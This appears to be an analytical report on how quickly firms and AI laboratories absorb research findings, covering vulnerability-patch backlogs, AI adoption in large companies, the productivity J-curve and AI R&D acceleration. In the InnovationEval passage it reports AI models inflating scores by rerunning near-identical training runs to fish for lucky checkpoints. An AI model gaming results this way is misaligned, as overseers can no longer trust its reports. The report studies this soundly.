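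Estimates of how many flaws maintainers have fixed also differ. Anthropic counts 629 patches, but VulnCheck found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public register of individual findings. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, adds that findings rose by 11,813 between early September and early November, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. The ledger is probably incomplete, since Garrity found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as it marks as fixed.

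Repairs are far behind reports, even on Anthropic's higher figure of 629 patches. If all of those patches were for reviewed flaws, two thirds of the 1,862 reviewed reports would still be unpatched. Some of those reports are recent, and maintainers may decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing.

On 22 May, the dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Over the next five months or so, the totals rose by about 650 reports and 100 patches a month. The number of unpatched reports tripled from about 1,500 to 4,460, which would take almost four years to clear at 100 patches a month. The true number of reports rose faster, because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates in November (Anthropic, 2026, *About this dashboard*).

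The share of reports with a patch doubled over the same period, from 6% to 12%. Repairs may simply be delayed and slowly catching up, but maintainers working at their limit could produce similar figures for a while, and two dates aren't enough to tell which is happening. Anthropic's reports average only seven or eight per project, though maintainers have other work too. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that curl now receives security reports at twice the rate of a year ago, and that the volume of findings is pushing maintainers to the edge of their capacity.

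### Repairs by software companies

According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's public dashboard leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly. Microsoft's monthly security releases suggest that a large company can increase its repairs very quickly. Before June, they covered about 100 flaws a month on average, according to Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026), which cites figures from Cisco's security researchers at Talos. They covered 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

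Microsoft went from 100 repairs a month to 1,415 in less than half a year. Penrose argued that a firm can only add experienced people gradually, which would suggest a slower rise, but Microsoft already employed many engineers who knew the code and could move them to repairs. A volunteer project has no such staff to reassign. Microsoft's figures are good evidence of higher throughput, but they don't include the number of known flaws it has yet to fix.

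A repair protects customers only once they install it. According to the credit rating company Moody's, organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days for other flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, notes that the data date from February 2026 and cover the previous two years. They therefore show how firms behaved before most of this year's surge. The gap of only 20 days suggests that many firms weren't patching the most dangerous flaws first, although some flaws may have become known targets only after firms had started working on them.

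A rise in the number of flaws probably slows installation less than repair. Microsoft bundles many repairs into one update, so a customer doesn't need fourteen times as many installations to apply fourteen times as many repairs. Testing that the update doesn't break anything may take longer, but much of the work is the same for a large bundle as for a small one. Few other findings can be applied in bundles like this, and a factory, for example, can't install a hundred new coatings in one evening.

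Figures on old, unpatched flaws look worse. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from the security vendor Detectify on 1,293 firms, in which 86% to 97% of the open flaws rated critical or high were at least 90 days old. A firm can have a backlog like this even if it repairs most flaws quickly, because the few it neglects accumulate. Suppose a firm discovers 100 flaws a month, repairs 95 within a week and leaves the other five for five years. At any time it has about 22 recent flaws and 300 neglected ones, so nearly 90% of its open flaws are over 90 days old.

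### What an unrepaired flaw costs

Firms can have good reasons not to deal with some published software flaws. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws, and this share has stayed steady as the total has grown. In the Microsoft analysis *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) also find that real attacks concentrate on a small subset. They recommend ranking flaws by how likely attackers are to exploit them, how exposed the system is and how far the damage could spread.

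Suppose a company has 1,000 security flaws, attackers would exploit 14 of them, and each attack would cost $1 million. Its staff can repair 100. If they choose at random, they prevent 1.4 attacks on average and the company loses $12.6 million. If a good ranking puts 10 of the 14 among the first 100, the company loses $4 million. The backlog is 900 flaws in both cases, so its size is a poor guide to the loss.

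The flaws that AI finds may be even less dangerous than average. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, whereas a share of 1.4% would imply about six. The difference could easily be chance with such small numbers, and attackers have had little time to use flaws published this year.

A steady share still means more work, because 1.4% of 48,150 flaws is about 670 and 1.4% of 100,222 is about 1,400. Estimates of how much the danger has grown differ. Talos compared a 105% rise in published flaws with a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a Google estimate that exploitation grew by almost 100%. The exploited share fell by a third on Talos's figure and hardly changed on Google's. Both figures imply that the number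 of important repairs has grown no faster than the total number of flaws, and perhaps much more slowly.

The low share could rise, however. Attackers ignore some flaws because exploiting them takes skill and time, and because defenders have already repaired them. Moody's warns that AI agents can already exploit flaws and compromise systems within days. If AI makes attacks quick and easy enough, flaws that are now safe to leave alone could become dangerous. A company that overlooks a flaw may be attacked by somebody who has read the same report, whereas a battery maker that overlooks a useful coating at worst falls behind a rival that adopts it.

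Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. If so, much of the backlog comes from searching decades of software for the first time, and firms may need extra repair capacity for only a few years. Research has no comparable stock for AI to exhaust, so a backlog of findings could keep growing.

### Reviewing code that AI writes

AI can both find flaws and write patches for them, but somebody has to review the patches. Suppose an engineer takes eight hours to write a patch and a colleague takes two hours to review it. If AI writes the patches with almost no staff time and every one is correct, the same staff can release five times as many. If only 30% are correct and rejecting a bad one also takes two hours, each good patch requires 6.7 hours of review, and output rises by only 50%.

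In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated security flaws, varying the instructions and feedback the models received. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Few patches met this standard. Some closed only part of the flaw, and some passed the tests without removing its cause.

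Patches of that last kind are especially laborious to review because automatic tests can't weed them out. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that AI repair needs supervision by engineers who know the code. Their evidence covers only six flaws, chosen for difficulty, and both models now have stronger successors. Simple repairs are probably much more reliable. But the hard cases matter for release times, since a company may hold back an update until its last serious patch is ready.

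If AI doubles the number of proposed changes but the number released stays the same, the bottleneck has moved from writing to review. A company that measures its progress by lines of code or number of patches would miss this. Better measures are the number of changes reviewed and released, and how long each change waits for a reviewer.

### AI use in large American companies

Most data on firms cover whether they use AI, rather than whether they use the results of automated research. An insurer that gives its staff a chatbot has adopted one new technology, whereas a carmaker that uses a battery material discovered by AI has absorbed a finding, even if it uses no AI itself. Studies of AI adoption therefore show how quickly firms reorganise around one important technology, but not how many separate findings they could absorb each year.

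Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, studied 510 large listed companies from 2016 to 2025. They extracted the passages about AI from each company's annual report to the US securities regulator and had a language model score them from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5. Another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected financial results. Together they made up 21% of companies, up from 5% in 2022. The paper also reports in its conclusion that deep adoption rose from 1% to 5.7%, apparently among companies outside technology.

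Technology companies made up two thirds of those scoring 4 or 5. Among software and services firms, 70% had reached deep integration. About 85% of banks were at the pilot stage, where AI is part of some products or processes but the company doesn't yet emphasise financial effects. Nearly half of utilities reported no adoption. A company that discovers something useful with AI may therefore have to sell it to industries that have barely begun to use AI, although a utility can buy a better transformer without using AI itself.

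The scores agree fairly well with other data. Across industries, they have a correlation of 0.76 with a Census Bureau survey and 0.87 with companies' spending on AI products in 2025. But annual reports show what companies tell investors, which may not be what they do. Apple scored 1 in every year, though it has long built machine learning into its phones. The Census survey uses a looser definition and gives a higher figure for big companies. In March 2026, 35% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks.

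Yu and colleagues found no significant gain in revenue per employee at any level of adoption. Outside technology, companies in the exploration and pilot stages had about 4% less revenue per employee than expected without adoption. For deep adopters outside technology, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 7% in either direction. These companies could therefore have had a useful productivity gain that the study didn't detect, but not a transformative one.

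Revenue per employee is also a crude measure. It rises when a company raises its prices or hands work to contractors, and it doesn't account for capital. Yu and colleagues suggest that real gains might not show up in it because employees don't use the tools much, a different step limits the company's output, or managers haven't yet adjusted their staffing. The second reason is the weak-links argument applied to a single company. For example, faster contract drafting doesn't bring in more revenue if customers take just as long to sign.

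### The productivity J-curve

Another explanation is that the costs come before the benefits. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. A firm that adopts a major technology has to retrain people, reorganise its data and redesign its processes. These are investments, but accounts mostly record them as ordinary costs, so the firm appears to produce less from the same inputs.

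Suppose a firm has 100 employees and annual revenue of $20 million. Ten of the employees spend a year redesigning its work around AI, and revenue falls to $18 million. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the firm has in effect invested the lost $2 million in lasting new methods. If these raise revenue to $23 million the following year, productivity is 15% above its starting level. Someone who looked only at the first year would conclude that AI had made the firm less productive.

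Profits in Yu and colleagues' data roughly follow this pattern. Outside technology, the profit margins of companies in the pilot stage were 2.7 percentage points lower than they would have been without adoption, while those of deep adopters were 12.6 points higher. Technology companies showed no such dip. The dip is less certain than the rise, because it is no longer statistically significant after accounting for shocks common to each sector. But the rise rests on very few companies, and a company with growing profits can more easily afford an ambitious AI project.

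Poor early results don't prove that better ones are coming, as Choo (2026) points out in *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms*, a review of research on how firms use new resources. A failed project and the bottom of a J-curve can look identical for a year or two. Following the same firms for longer would help to tell the two apart, especially if the earliest adopters started to improve while later adopters with similar projects were still in the dip.

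The J-curve also limits how many findings a firm can absorb each year. Suppose each adoption takes up 2% of a firm's output for two years, then raises output by 3% permanently. A firm that makes one adoption a year always has two in progress, which take up 4% of its output. With ten a year, they take up 40%. At 25 a year, the firm would spend its entire output on reorganising and could adopt nothing more, even though every adoption was worth making. Halving the time each adoption takes would double this limit.

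### Investments that make AI useful

Firms differ in how ready they are for this work. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examined records from January 2024 to March 2026 of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that organisations buy for their staff. They also compared 417 American listed companies that used it with 11,784 that did not. The median company that used it had annual revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the median company that did not.

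Companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise differed from others in more than size. Chatterji and colleagues estimated how much each company had built up by 2021 in three complements, which are investments that make a new technology more useful. They based the estimates on past spending on R&D, past spending on sales and administration, and the value of the company's software, all per employee. Companies with more of each were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise later. The link was strongest for sales and administration, which includes much of what firms spend on management and training.

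This fits Cohen and Levinthal's claim that earlier investment helps firms use outside knowledge. The investments clearly came before the adoption, but that doesn't show they caused it. A company full of office workers spends a lot on administration and also has more use for a chatbot than a mining company does. When Chatterji and colleagues left out technology and other research-intensive sectors, the link with administrative spending halved and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the firms counted as non-users may use AI from OpenAI's competitors. All five researchers work for OpenAI or received payment from it.

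The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose almost fourfold in firms that already had the product by June, so employees kept finding uses for months after they got access. But the volume of text is a poor guide to its value. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same firm, while executives sent fewer. Junior employees can speed up their own tasks, but they usually can't redesign the process those tasks belong to.

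Choo describes the same gap between obtaining a resource and using it productively. In one study that Choo cites, customer service workers resolved more issues per hour with an AI assistant, but this doesn't show that their employers offered better products or grew faster. Another found that firms in cities with plenty of outside expertise needed fewer internal resources to adopt advanced internet technology. A firm that lacks complementary resources may therefore be able to hire some of them locally, much as American companies came to rely on universities and start-ups for work their own laboratories once did.

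### Electrification as a yardstick

Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. Thomas Edison's first central power station in New York opened in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, according to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). They reached half about two decades later. Early adopters often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines around the flow of materials instead of the source of power. Many owners delayed this change until their old buildings and equipment wore out.

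Lags have become shorter since then. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones. This lag covers only the time a technology takes to reach a country, and firms there can take much longer to use it well. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

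AI appears to be spreading faster than electric motors did. If the share of S&P 500 companies scoring 4 or 5 keeps rising by about five percentage points a year, it will pass 50% in 2031, nine years after it stood at 5%. Electric motors took about twenty years to make the same gain. The comparison is rough, because the AI figure is based on how large companies describe themselves, while the figure for motors is based on horsepower in all factories. Adoption also rarely grows at a constant rate.

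Taken at face value, it means that firms now reorganise around a major technology about twice as fast as they did a century ago. In the absorption models, that would roughly double the absorption rate, for example from 10% to 20% a year. If research became ten times faster, firms with this doubled rate would still use a smaller share of the best available technology than they do today, whether absorption works as a delay or a ceiling.

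## Judging whether AI can do the absorbing

The comparison with electric motors depends on people still doing the reorganising. Optimists about explosive growth expect AI to take over much of that work too. In their scenario, a battery firm's AI agents read every paper on coatings, including papers in fields that nobody at the firm has studied. Once one agent has learned to run a qualification programme, the firm starts a hundred copies. Firms that can't work this way lose their customers to new firms that can, so nobody has to wait for an old organisation to change. If all this happened, the absorption rate Φ could rise as fast as the pace of research, and absorption would no longer be the limit.

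### Reading across fields

As knowledge accumulates, people need longer to learn what others have discovered. Benjamin Jones named this the burden of knowledge in 2009. Boussaid, Heemskerk and colleagues (2026) write in *From Replacement to Orchestration* that it leads researchers to train for longer, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams. The burden makes results harder to absorb as well as to discover. Judging a coating that draws on polymer chemistry, electrochemistry and machine design may take three specialists, who have to understand one another. An AI system that has learned from all three literatures could do the first reading alone.

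In Cohen and Levinthal's account, people link new knowledge to old, so firms stay close to their existing fields. Pedota argues in *Minds and machines* that AI instead finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data, so it can point a firm towards fields where its staff have no background. A firm that had stopped investing in a field might then find it easier to return.

But Pedota, who interviewed experts at eight firms built around AI, concludes that a firm's history still matters. A firm needs data from its own past operations and people who know how to adjust the AI systems and fit them into its work, and both take time to build up. Conditions at these eight firms were unusually good for AI, so an ordinary manufacturer would probably find AI harder to use.

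Firms also need knowledge that isn't published. The literature may explain why a coating works, but not why one production line leaves bubbles in it on humid days. If the operators know the reason but have never written it down, an AI system has to get it from them or from sensors the firm may not have installed. AI's clearest advantage in absorption is therefore in handling the burden of knowledge, which mostly concerns noticing findings and making a first judgement of them.

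Marc Heemskerk, who heads the innovation office at the chip equipment maker ASML, expects research agents to test millions of hypotheses in parallel and the bottleneck to move from thinking to validating. Mérouane Debbah of Khalifa University expects it to move to choosing and framing problems. Both opinions are informed guesses from four interviews that Boussaid and colleagues conducted, and three of the four interviewees are among the paper's five authors.

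### Copying what one system has learned

In Penrose's account, a firm grows slowly because experienced managers have to train each newcomer. AI agents could avoid this limit because a copy of a trained agent needs no training. If an agent has learned to plan a production line changeover, the firm can run another copy for the cost of the computing power.

That cost is falling quickly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers, conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They expect at least the mental work that today's AI can do to become a commodity, a change they call "cognitive industrialization". They also note that more advanced systems may need much more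 computing power, and that any mental tasks AI still can't do would become bottlenecks.

The ability to copy AI agents is a strong reason to doubt that a shortage of trained office staff will limit the absorption of research results. The argument is weaker where sites differ, because a hundred copies of an agent that knows one factory would each still have to learn about the plant where it will work.

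Copies also share mistakes. Suppose 1,000 plants each rely on their own engineer, and each engineer has a 2% chance of misjudging a coating's safe temperature. On average, 20 plants get it wrong, and they have a chance to notice because the other 980 got it right. If all the plants instead use copies of one system with the same 2% chance of error, probably none of them gets it wrong, but there is a 2% chance that they all make the same mistake. The expected number of errors is the same, but firms would have good reason to test such a system more carefully before relying on it, and that takes time.

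Absorption also needs things that can't be copied, such as factories and customers' trust. A factory for a new car battery can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build. A carmaker trusts a supplier partly because its earlier cells have lasted, and a new supplier can't build that record faster by being more intelligent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar point about medicine, where no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed.

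Somebody also has to take legal responsibility for what an AI agent does. The agent can't pay damages, so a firm or its insurer has to accept the risk, and may want a person to check the agent's plans first. An agent that has worked out the best way to rebuild a production line also still needs somebody with the authority to stop the line.

Suppose a firm takes six years to get a new coating from a journal to its production line. Desk work, meaning reading, planning and design, takes two of those years, and tests, construction and approvals take the other four. If AI did all the desk work instantly, the firm would still need four years, so it would absorb the coating 1.5 times as fast. If research had become ten times faster, that would be far too little to keep up.

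### Limits of ability and limits of choice

Some of those four years are needed because machines can't yet do the work, and some because people don't allow them to. If a robot can't install a coating machine, better robots would solve the problem. A rule that a regulator must approve a medicine lasts until somebody with authority changes it, although better AI may change the regulator's mind.

Forecasters can go wrong by confusing limits on what AI is able to do with limits on what it is allowed to do. A forecast based only on ability will be too fast if a legislature requires human approval. If governments drop such rules under competitive pressure, a forecast that treats them as permanent will be too slow. Countries and industries can also set different rules, so the same AI system could remove a limit in one country or industry but not in another.

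Many limits combine the two. A rule may require a qualified engineer to approve every change to a process. If each review takes half a day, one engineer can approve 440 changes in a year of 220 working days. If AI prepares the evidence and a review takes an hour, the same engineer can approve 1,760. The rule is a choice, but the number of approvals depends on how quickly a person can form a judgement. Faster approvals help only if the engineer can still recognise a bad change.

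### New firms instead of retrained ones

Customers got electronic calculators even though some calculator makers failed to master electronics. New firms could likewise organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from firms that can't adapt. Anthropic writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, and that if AI development becomes largely automated, it could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Retraining would matter much less if firms like this could take over whole industries.

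Displacement is a plausible route in software, where a new firm can rent its computers and reach customers online. But it has to happen very often to keep up with fast research. In the extreme case, old firms never learn and each new firm starts with the best methods of its day. If frontier technology grows at 2% a year, a firm takes ten years to fall to 82% of the frontier. At 20% growth, it takes one year, so the economy would have to replace its firms ten times as often to keep them equally close to the frontier.

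That is hard to imagine for industries with expensive equipment. If a battery plant took three years to build, and its owner couldn't change the design during construction, it would open with a little over half of frontier technology. Its investors might also hesitate to pay for a plant that a newer one would soon replace. New firms would have to keep learning after they opened, so they would need the same absorptive capacity they were supposed to make unnecessary.

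There is little evidence of displacement so far. Decker and colleagues found that workers in the United States were moving less readily to more productive firms even before the current AI systems. The listed companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise were also much larger than those that didn't. Both findings could soon be out of date, since new firms built around AI agents have had little time to grow. But for now, established firms' advantages in money, data and customers seem to partly make up for their slowness.

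### Whether people stay able to judge the results

Cohen and Levinthal's theory also implies that automating research could make its results harder to absorb. People learn to absorb research by doing research themselves, so a firm that leaves it to machines could receive more findings while its staff become worse at recognising the good ones.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) argues that a firm has to keep the expertise that AI appears to replace, because generative AI produces mistakes that look like correct answers to anyone who doesn't know the subject. In the paper's model, the effect on junior staff depends on how the firm uses AI. If AI does the juniors' tasks, the firm hires fewer juniors but requires them to know more, because they have to check its work. If AI helps juniors with tasks they still do themselves, the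 firm can hire people who know less.

They cite two employment studies that fit the first case. In the occupations most exposed to AI, early-career employment fell by about 13% after 2022, while senior employment held steady or rose. Firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9–10% within six quarters, mostly by hiring fewer people. Other causes could have contributed to the first decline, but the second comes from comparing adopters with other firms.

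A reduction of that size would do little damage for a long time. Suppose a firm has 100 experts who each stay for 25 years, so it needs four new ones a year. If it hires 10% fewer juniors and gets 3.6 new experts a year, it still has 96 after ten years. If the remaining juniors also learn less, and only half of them become able to judge research on their own, the firm gains 1.8 experts a year and has 78 after ten years. How much people learn from supervising AI therefore matters more than the fall in hiring that the studies have measured.

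Evidence on learning is more limited. Boussaid and colleagues cite an analysis of 211 million lines of code by GitClear, a company that measures programmers' work. It found that 76% of developers had released code they didn't fully understand, and that the share of code reverted or rewritten within two weeks rose by 39% in projects that used AI heavily. Developers may have been experimenting more because changes had become easier to make, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that they had become less skilled.

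There are similar signs inside AI companies. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months, and another described days when everything broke and they realised they no longer knew what they had been doing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that fewer researchers now come to the sessions where colleagues help them fix their experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as the removal of a bottleneck, and it probably is, but researchers could also use those sessions to learn how the company's systems work.

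If AI became a good judge of research, a decline in human judgement would do less harm. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Models that saw only the earlier part of the session suggested a next step, and another model, which knew how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher did. The best model's suggestion won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. AI judgement is therefore improving and could provide a useful second opinion, but in April it could not replace the judgement of a good researcher.

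None of this shows that automation has already made experienced researchers worse at judging results. A company could test this by giving flawed results to two groups of researchers, one that had delegated its research to AI for a year and one that had not, and counting the flaws each group found. The test would be especially useful before the experts who learned without AI retire.

### A test on machine-learning research

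AI laboratories offer the easiest conditions for AI to absorb its own discoveries. The same company makes the discovery and uses it, its product is software, and it doesn't have to persuade a carmaker or wait for a new factory. If absorption remains slow there, it will probably remain slow in most other places, but easy absorption there would be much weaker evidence that hospitals or battery makers could do the same.

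The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole project in this field. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the evaluation, InnovationEval. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and asked them to invent a better way of training a model after its initial training. The models had no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI system had seen the paper describing that method.

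On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from the human method, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the two methods after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains made outside the rules, Sol achieved 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both systems inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation, which Fable 5 described in its records as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Researchers therefore had to check every result, which is the cost of verification that Catalini and colleagues emphasise.

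The follow-up is more relevant to absorption. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the published method in their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. In another experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result, so access to the finding wasn't enough for them to use it fully, even in software.

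InnovationEval covers one human method and a few AI systems, so another task could produce a very different figure. The systems are also improving fast, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models would have a year earlier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The 15% is good evidence that AI couldn't run this kind of research alone in autumn 2026, but poor evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2028.

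### What the laboratories report

The laboratories themselves report much larger effects, mostly from AI working alongside people. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain and the fourfold estimate is probably somewhat too high.

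OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 workdays for each workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. These figures don't measure what the agents achieved. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

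METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure AI's effect on progress itself at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. It adds that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

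A doubling is much less than an eightfold increase in code. The two would be consistent if coding had made up 57% of the work and had become eight times as fast, while the other 43% had not changed. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise the pace to only 2.3 times its original level. The calculation is rough because lines of code are a poor measure of work, but it fits what Anthropic says about its own bottlenecks. People can no longer review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and the company has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue.

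Anthropic has started to automate the review as well. It estimates that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents if it had reviewed every change. That would help considerably, but people would still have to catch the other two thirds, or customers would run into them.

So at Anthropic the bottleneck has moved at least partly from writing code to reviewing it and choosing what to do. Those steps were not much slower, since the company's overall pace still roughly doubled. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", although the company had told investors only that it might do so imminently.

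*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares published discoveries across several fields. It finds that discovery has accelerated sharply for software flaws and somewhat in mathematics, but not dramatically for better optimisations. AI companies may be keeping some of their optimisations secret, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's figures apply elsewhere.

Anthropic also provides an example of a finding that didn't transfer well. Its agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the solution didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so the company couldn't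 simply put it to use.

### A bound while people still do some of the tasks

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for how much people's remaining tasks can hold AI research back. If L is the number of researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do, research capacity can't exceed:

maximum capacity = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

This is the maximum capacity with an unlimited supply of AI work. Before automation, α is zero and capacity is L. If AI can do 80% of the tasks and σ is one half, the maximum is L × 0.2^(−2), or 25 times the original capacity. As in Benjamin Jones's formula, one factor of five comes from moving people to the remaining tasks, and the other comes from the automated tasks no longer limiting capacity.

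The table shows the limit as a multiple of what the researchers could do alone. The paper itself uses a σ of 0.61.

| Tasks that people still do | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 74% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 10 | 25 | 62 |
| 10% | 27 | 100 | 370 |

The first row uses a real figure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The limit of 2.2 is close to METR's estimate of a doubled pace, but this could easily be a coincidence. Anthropic's share of work isn't the same as the model's share of tasks, and AI also helps people with the other 74%.

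The limit rises steeply as people's share of the tasks shrinks. If AI could do everything except review results and fit them into the next model, and those jobs made up 10% of the tasks, research capacity could still grow a hundredfold with a σ of one half. Human absorption would be a bottleneck, but research could still accelerate enormously.

But reaching the limit takes a very large amount of AI work. If AI can do 80% of the tasks but the available computers can run only the equivalent of ten AI researchers for each human researcher, capacity rises to 9.6 times its original level instead of 25 times. If AI can then do every task, the same computers raise capacity to only 11 times its original level. An explosion requires AI both to take over more tasks and to become more efficient, so that the same computers do more research.

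*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates from recent trends that AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough, while efficiency is on the borderline. Its estimate of r for efficiency is 1.07, against a threshold of 1, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that allow for this uncertainty, acceleration becomes self-sustaining in 49% of cases. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so the true chance could be lower.

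### Whether computing power replaces human time as the limit

An AI laboratory has to test new ideas by running experiments on models, and each experiment uses computing power. People disagree about how large these experiments have to be. Suppose a laboratory can spend as much computing power on experiments as on its largest training run. If it can learn what it needs from small models that each use a thousandth of that computing power, it can run 1,000 experiments. If only models that use a tenth of it are informative, it can run ten, and a million AI researchers would have to share them.

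Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, conclude that software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't know whether experiments do have to grow that way. Small experiments may reveal little about much larger models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small ones, and more research could improve those predictions. Training time could also be a limit, since a run can take three months or more.

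OpenAI's data show how valuable computing power has become. After early tests in August suggested that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, the company allowed researchers to run Astra only in more secure systems. The number of GPUs assigned to this class of model for one kind of training fell by 59% the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other uses waiting, which is consistent with a backlog of experiments that need computing power.

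The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record at OpenAI in August. Agents made experiments easier to run, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the record doesn't show which mattered more. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration over the past year. Computing power could still become the limit once AI has removed other limits, and OpenAI expects it to become more important.

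Unlike human attention, computing power is something a company can buy more of. But the industries that make the chips and build the power supply absorb new technology much more slowly than AI laboratories do. If AI research comes to depend on these industries, their slow absorption will affect the laboratories too, however easily the laboratories absorb new technology themselves.

### Delays that laboratories choose

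Computers and human reviewers limit what laboratories can do, but laboratories can also decide to wait. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that companies should slow down enough to develop AI safely, though he considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his announcement that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

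Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. This deliberately delays absorption, because the company would already have the better model but would not yet use it for its own research.

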